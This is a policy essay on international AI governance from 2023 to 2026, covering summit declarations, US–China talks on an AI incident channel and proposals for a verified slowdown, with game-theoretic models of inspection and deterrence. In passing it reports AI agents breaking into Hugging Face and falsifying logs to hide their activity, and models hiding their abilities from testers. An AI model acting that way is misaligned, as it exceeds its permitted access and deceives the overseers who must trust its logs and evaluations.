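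The BWC shows the limits of relying on a lack of incentive to build something dangerous. Nixon also thought biological weapons had little value, which made it easier for the United States to accept a treaty without inspections. Soviet leaders evidently valued them more. Most states can sign a ban because they have little to gain from what it prohibits, but one state or group that disagrees may be enough to cause the disaster. Kalra and colleagues think someone might still build mirror life if they dismissed the warnings, believed they could contain the organism or wanted a weapon they thought they could control.

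A ban on mirror life would be easier to enforce in one respect. Inspectors looking for biological weapons have to judge what a germ is for, but if a treaty banned all mirror organisms, finding one would prove a violation. By then it might be too late to contain the organism, so inspectors would need to watch the earlier steps, where useful and dangerous work overlap. They would then have to judge the purpose of the work, as under the BWC, and companies making mirror-image drugs would have the same reasons to keep inspectors out.

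Acting early helps because no company yet depends on mirror organisms and no army has a stockpile it wants to keep. But the restraint hasn't been seriously tested, because the scientists who now hold back from this work mostly agree that they should.

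## AI diplomacy from Bletchley to Shenzhen, 2023–2026

Governments expect much more from advanced AI than anyone expects from mirror bacteria, so they would give up more by holding back. They have still met regularly since November 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI. Large groups of countries have negotiated declarations at AI summits and resolutions at the United Nations. The United States and China have also held their own talks, and in 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. None of this diplomacy has limited how fast anyone may develop AI.

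### Four summits and their declarations

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, despite objections from some British politicians. All 28 countries present and the EU endorsed a declaration recognising the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but accepted no limits on their developers. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

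At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU gave innovation and inclusiveness the same standing as safety. Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model giving terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves, which was the closest any of the summits came to a commitment to slow down.

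About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Paris declaration of February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials said it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

A year later the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, where the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

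| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Nobody who attended | The main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China | Safety is one of three aims; ministers plan risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | A short passage on trust and the earlier summits |
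| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Security as a basis for trust and economic benefits |

The summits' emphasis moved from safety towards growth. The Bletchley declaration praised AI's benefits, but most of its commitments concerned risk. The Paris and New Delhi texts dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and development. The summits' names changed in the same way, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

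Competition explains only part of this change, which began in Seoul, eight months before Trump returned to office. India and many of the other countries that joined later had no frontier developers to restrain, and they had good reason to ask who would benefit from AI. A declaration that 80 governments can accept is also likely to require less of each of them. But the Trump administration equated safety rules with losing the race, which made it harder to return to the subject of catastrophic risk.

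### Institutes, the United Nations and China's proposal

Some of the safety work moved from the summits to specialists. In November 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare ways of testing models. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They have jointly tested models in several languages and, more recently, agents. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

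This work can make a later agreement easier, because two governments cannot agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities if they measure those capabilities differently. But the institutes have no power over developers, and the two most important rivals do not test together.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research but cannot prescribe policy, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. American diplomats called the panel an overreach.

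In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. China presents the organisation mainly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards. The proposal would appeal to governments that resent American chip controls, and the organisation would give China more influence over the standards its companies have to meet abroad.

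The American AI Action Plan, published the same week, listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies among its aims. Each government therefore has reason to suspect that the other's preferred forum is part of the competition, which is one reason they might find bilateral talks easier.

### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions.

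According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States called the meeting "candid and constructive", and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In August 2024 a Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), pointed to a second round, which never took place. Asia Society attributes the channel's collapse after the change of president mainly to how the two governments had staffed it.

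The one substantive agreement of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, outside the talks. Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the two governments had apparently not discussed in Geneva, and agreed to develop military AI prudently. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* notes that China's account of the meeting repeated the point about nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the overall results of this diplomacy "modest".

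The nuclear statement required little of either government. No leader is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear war, and the statement allows AI to help with warning and planning. The public promises not to automate the decision were still useful, because fear that the other side might automate it could push each government to do the same. However, neither government can check that the other is keeping its promise.

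Trump and Xi restarted the official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The opening summary of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) emphasises "strategic stability" and plans for later visits. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

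The break-ins by American AI agents that summer gave the two governments something more specific to discuss. Before the Washington summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that Chinese officials worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Trump often makes the same complaint about China, presenting it as the country without guardrails.

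### What the September texts contain

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's name for AI.

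The Chinese version closely matches the American one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for incidents. The main difference is that China kept the term "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name.

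Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that both countries would work to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their militaries, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

The agreement on the channel is unusually clear evidence because both governments published it in nearly the same terms. They agreed less about the purpose of their relationship. Both endorsed "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but Wang said fairness meant that neither side would seek a "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). An American policy of AI dominance conflicts with that definition. Trump said at the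 time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What counts as an incident, and who picks up the phone

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The published texts also do not name the agencies that would run it.

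Specialists interviewed by VOA suggest different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

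If an American agent copied files from a Chinese company without damaging anything, Triolo's definition would require a call and Chan's probably would not. A low threshold gives early warning but could overwhelm officials with minor cases. It would also oblige each government to admit embarrassing failures that the other might never have noticed. A high threshold avoids both problems, but the call might come only after the victim had started to suspect an attack.

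Triolo points out that each government would first need a way to learn about incidents from its own companies. No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. California's law does, but developers report to the state and have up to 15 days to do so. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this rule is better suited to attacks on a company than to attacks carried out by an AI laboratory's own agent.

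A channel between governments therefore depends on domestic regulation. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese hospital and OpenAI told nobody, the White House could not alert Beijing. Requiring developers to report such incidents quickly would make the channel useful without delaying model releases.

The choice of agency matters because the Geneva channel did not outlast the people who staffed it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. The US Treasury has led the recent talks, but the office that tests models is in the Commerce Department, and the two departments have fought over chip sales. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to".

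The governments must also decide how much to reveal. A useful warning might describe the software flaw that an agent exploited, so that the other country could fix it. But the same warning could reveal how capable the agent was, or give the recipient a flaw to exploit elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

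In a New York speech nine days before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent raised expectations for the dialogue. He said he expected the governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

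The day after the summit, he announced the agreement on military decisions. His statements to CNBC, reported by AsiaOne, contain at least two versions of it:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a person being involved.

The broader version could cover a drone choosing a target. Under the narrower one, a general could order an operation and leave every later decision to machines. As Udinmwen notes, the governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much a person must do.

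Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese readout quoted by Global Times. This general principle is compatible with Bessent's account, but the published reports of the readout do not mention a commitment on military decisions. The Straits Times reports only a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

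CNA reported just after the summit that the White House had not released its own readout, and none appears to have followed by early December. The evidence for a military commitment is therefore an interview given by one of the officials who negotiated with China. He was probably describing something the presidents discussed, but he had reason to present the trip as a success, and his wording does not show whether China considers itself bound.

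Another reason for caution is that in February 2026, at a conference in Spain, both countries declined to join 35 others in a declaration on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for the use of AI weapons. Either government may have disliked other parts of the text or preferred to settle such questions with its main rival. But a state that expects its drones or air defences to need split-second decisions has more to lose from a rule on all military decisions than from one on nuclear weapons.

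Trump described a wider agreement than Bessent did. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both presidents wanted moderate safety regulation, according to CNA.

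This seems to contradict his attack on "globalist regulation" at the same summit, but he may prefer a bargain with Xi to rules that dozens of countries help write. Such a bargain would leave other countries exposed to the risks without a vote on how to limit them.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In early December Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian outlet Vesti.ru. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents. Tariffs are likely to take up much of their time, because their trade truce expires on 10 January. Analysts cited by the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm expect more ceremony than progress on the main disputes.

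### How a warning can prevent retaliation

CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how an incident channel could help and when it would fail.

Suppose American AI agents cause 100 serious incidents in China over many years. Of these, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks. China retaliates whenever it thinks there is more than a 15 percent chance that an incident was an attack. Without further information, it puts the chance at 20 percent each time. It therefore retaliates after all 100 incidents, including the 80 accidents.

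Now suppose the United States uses the channel to report 72 of the 80 accidents and also falsely reports 6 of the 20 attacks as accidents. Of the 78 reports China receives, 6, or about 8 percent, concern attacks. That is below China's limit, so it does not retaliate after a report. Of the 22 unreported incidents, 14 are attacks, so China retaliates when an incident goes unreported.

The number of accidents that lead to retaliation falls from 80 to 8, but China leaves 6 attacks unanswered. If the United States called all 20 attacks accidents, the reports would no longer reassure China, because 20 of the 92, or about 22 percent, would be false.

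A government therefore needs a way to show that it is telling the truth. It could share records of what the agent did, or call before the victim notices anything. Records may not be enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA. Officials who have already worked together on smaller incidents could more easily judge whether an explanation was plausible.

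### Whether safer racing leads to restraint

The channel does nothing to slow development. A secret project that goes well creates no incident to report, so the channel would not reveal that a rival was pulling ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves only if each sees the other's progress soon enough to respond. An accident report would usually come too late for that and might reveal little about the AI system's abilities.

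Making a race safer can even remove a reason to restrain it. Suppose better communication halved the chances of disaster in the first section's trust game. Each state's expected loss would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 if one state raced and from 2 to 1 if both did, giving these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0.25, 3.25 |
| A races | 3.25, 0.25 | 1, 1 |

Each state would now do better by racing, whatever the other did, so this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A joint race would be less harmful than before, when each state's payoff was 0, but joint restraint would no longer be stable. If communication reduced the chances of disaster by less than a third, the states would still be in a trust game.

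A real incident channel would probably have a smaller effect than that, because it deals with misunderstandings and does little about misuse or loss of control. A channel is still worth having, since two states that will race anyway are better off racing more safely, but fewer accidents alone would not persuade them to slow down.

### Confidence-building, or as far as the rivalry allows

Supporters of the talks reasonably reply that the channel could change what each government believes about the other, and in a trust game each side's choice depends on those beliefs. Officials who see their counterparts report failures honestly, and learn how they test models, have some evidence about whether the other side would hold back. That evidence would be stronger if reporting the failures had been embarrassing or expensive.

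The talks can begin without trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman says the unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have led for seven years rest on mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

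In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Under that 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see a practical benefit. They want the forum set up before a crisis occurs.

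The same precedent shows how fragile a channel can be. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though a channel existed. An AI incident could easily happen at a similar moment, and a government might again show its anger by refusing to talk.

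Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Even so, McGuire told a panel that the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

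A more suspicious view is that talking has become an end in itself. Kuo Yujen, a professor at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, told Emarat Al Youm that the year's summits had achieved Xi's aim of drawing things out and continuing to talk. The talks can also serve Trump by letting him claim progress on AI safety without asking Congress for a law.

The evidence so far fits McGuire's account better than the hope that these steps will naturally lead to restraint. In six months the two governments promised a dialogue, then announced an incident channel, and then a principle for military decisions. But none of these steps required either government to give up an advantage it clearly wanted, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

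The plan to exchange testing methods offers more than the incident channel does, because each government could learn which dangerous abilities the other tests for, and the two could begin to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. If both then required their developers to pass comparable tests, the talks would affect the speed of the race for the first time, and each side would want proof that the other was enforcing the tests. Before that, the governments could name the offices that will answer the incident channel and agree on what counts as an incident, without delaying developers.

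## Proposals for a verified slowdown of frontier AI

In the summer and autumn of 2026, some people who build frontier AI proposed that governments prepare to limit how fast anyone may develop it. Anyone proposing such a limit has to explain why a rival wouldn't overtake a country that slowed down.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted Washington's help to build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody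 had the means to slow everyone at once. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The request was modest because a government could fund verification research without giving up any of its lead. But OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier, and some people wanted more. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

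On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
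- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

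To address the fear of being overtaken, Anthropic's CEO proposes slowing China too. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He considers a worldwide pause unlikely.

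Altman agreed with the plan and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed it but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would do little about accidents during a laboratory's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

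In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and pace the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, so part of the first step is under way. The other two steps depend on governments.

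### Plan A and the threat of sabotage

Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would require much more of states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the scenario. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The countries also make their research transparent.

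Plan A requires each country to discover cheating in time to respond. It does not require a permanent American lead, because neither country can overtake the other while both keep the agreement.

A third approach relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance could sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if those failed, by striking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The approach requires states to watch one another closely and keep the means to attack, so that they can stop a rival's sprint before it succeeds and need not fear it.

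The threat of sabotage could work without a treaty, but it requires each side to recognise a dangerous project early and to agree roughly on what counts as one. A state could hide its data centres, bury them or spread them out. A government might also mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance and start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman cite such attacks as a reason not to race at all. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of sabotage could also support cooperation between the United States and China, so it need not replace an agreement.

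### What inspectors could check

Hardware is the most practical thing to check. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find in data centres. Large data centres also need buildings, cooling and power supplies that are hard to hide from satellites.

By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 32,000 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. That number of operations is California's threshold for a frontier model. With servers and cooling, the chips would use around 45 megawatts, as much as a town with some 35,000 homes. Hiding such a site from a determined intelligence agency would be difficult. An agency that found it would still need to learn whether it was being used to train a model or serve customers.

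Better algorithms would make the same result easier to hide. If they cut the computation tenfold, the developer would need only about 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The algorithms themselves are easy to conceal because a researcher can carry the important idea in their head. As algorithms improved, a treaty that limited only the size of training runs would permit more capable models every year, and its parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

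Inspectors would also struggle to find out what a model can do. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models have hidden their abilities from testers. Embedded evaluators could help, because they would see the training process as well as the final answers. But Amodei designed that step for companies in democracies. China would have to trust evaluators whom American companies had let in, or send its own people into laboratories that the United States is trying to protect from Chinese spying.

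### How long a pause could last

Gan studies how much time a country would have to answer cheating. In his model, a leader and a follower both develop AI, and the follower is six months behind. It progresses through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, each month, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap, *G*. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

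T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

The follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a halted leader that is only six months ahead. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments and works backwards to infer that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share.

If both countries stop improving capabilities but continue safety research, the capability gap between them stays the same. However, Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power to do it with. If the follower waits until month 24 to cheat, it can catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. That catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time the leader has to react before a secret advance becomes decisive.

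To find out when the shrinking window would end an agreement, Gan gives the two countries these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Without inspections, the game between the two sides is a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs come from assumed values for survival, control and the costs of development, and from a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both sides pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance.

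Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get 1. If the chance of this is *p*, cheating is worth *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average. That is no more than the 2.5 from complying once *p* reaches about 32 percent.

If inspections would uncover cheating an average of *m* times a month, the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Reaching 32 percent requires *mw* to be about 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, or about 10.3/*w* at that chance of discovery. Neither country will accept a larger loss than 1.5, because that is what it gains when both pause instead of racing.

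| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. They may race sooner, because even when inspections cost less than this, each country does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

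In this example, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A defence ministry would probably want a higher chance of catching cheats. If the chance of successful cheating were reduced to 10 percent, each country would lose about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

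### What moves the date

An agreement could last longer if it also committed the follower to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, matching cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10 percent chance of catastrophe makes cooperation more valuable, so each country has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for inspections. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

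Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to at least month 31.8. Unlike the other dates, this one marks when the game stops applying, and cooperation may continue past it. By then, the rest of the planned 36-month pause is no longer than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before cheating could succeed. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting.

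Other changes shorten it:

- If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering cheating, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, it also lasts until month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not depend on copying, it catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could start if the cost halved.

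Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, far beyond any of these dates. The window shrinks because computing power grows, so a treaty that also limited new chips would slow the shrinking. Such a limit would be expensive, because the same chips also run AI for customers, and both governments want their economies to use much more AI.

The dates follow from scenario assumptions, and Gan does not present them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The game's risks are also milder than those in his simulation, where a full race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart a race so likely to kill everyone, so its threat to restart is not credible. An agreement then becomes possible only at month 6.1 and lasts until month 10.4. In a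 version where racing is much less risky, the agreement ends almost immediately.

The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level of AI first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for example in an attack. Whether it could do so affects the result at least as much as the cost of inspectors does.

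### When a domestic rule raises the global risk

Gan also simulates a race in which only the leader adopts rules and the follower keeps racing. One rule is a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader whenever its development becomes too dangerous. Another makes the leader's researchers use an AI model from some months earlier, so that AI speeds up AI research less. A third fixes the shares of the leader's computing power throughout, in this case at 5 percent for research and 25 percent for safety. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere.

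| Leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If each country's danger continues until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Fixed shares for research and safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling cuts the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, but it raises the follower's part of the global risk from 13 to 47 percentage points. This happens because the ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most powerful, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with weaker safety research. Fixed shares work better because they spread the delay over the whole period and greatly increase safety research.

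Global risk increases only under the first column's assumption that whoever finishes first ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's. Without it, the ceiling makes no visible difference and requiring older models slightly reduces the risk. The result is a reason to check when a domestic rule would slow development, but only weak evidence against such rules in general.

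Gan's model can also be used to roughly compare the measures Amodei wants against China. Halving diffusion, representing better protection of algorithms, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity, representing chip controls, lengthens it to only 13.3 months. The two cuts may not be equally difficult, and Gan doesn't include their costs. But a follower that gets most of its progress by copying is slowed more by having fewer algorithms to copy than by having fewer chips.

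### Inspections can expose secrets

The costs in Gan's game are for staff and equipment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify a security risk. Inspectors must see enough to show that a country is complying, but what they see may help its rival attack it or copy its weapons. If no level of inspection is both informative and safe enough, the countries will arm, even though both would prefer an agreement they could verify. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War. In 2001, American officials made a related objection to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

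Suppose each country in Gan's example also loses 0.5 from the exposure of secrets. Each will then spend at most 1 on monitoring, the critical window lengthens to 10.3 months, and the agreement lasts less than six months instead of almost 19. If the loss is 0.64 or more, the agreement never starts.

The AI secrets most worth stealing are algorithms and trained models. Plan A's transparent research would expose some of the algorithms, and the United States would probably lose more than China while the United States is ahead. A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage might welcome this because it would make each side's threats more credible, but a government that feared a surprise attack might refuse to sign.

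Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without seeing any code. Engineers have proposed devices that would report how much computation a chip had done without revealing what it computed, but nobody has shown that they could withstand tampering by a determined state. Countries could also begin with checks that reveal little and add stricter ones later, as Jervis recommended for trust games. These methods suit hardware best. Detecting hidden progress in algorithms, the hardest part, would be left to spies, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators.

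Coe and Vaynman's argument also implies that a country will accept more exposure to inspectors if it expects to gain more from restraint. A government that thought an AI race had an even chance of killing its own citizens might show inspectors things it would never reveal to save money on missiles.

### Missiles and refrigerators

Bitter rivals have managed this balance in nuclear arms control. The American–Soviet agreements of 1972 relied largely on satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without visiting them. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried while covers hid the warheads' design. A 1989 American government paper cited by Gan separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having time to respond.

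The third task was easier with missiles because, when each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones changed little and building enough to matter took years. By contrast, a country that secretly trained a much better AI model could copy it onto every suitable chip it owned within days. In Gan's model, research capacity also becomes twice as useful every year while a treaty is in force, which isn't true of missile silos. Nuclear agreements can fail for political reasons too. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

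The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country takes part. Its members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for alternatives. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to supply chips to countries that stayed out, though this would become less effective against China as it learned to make its own.

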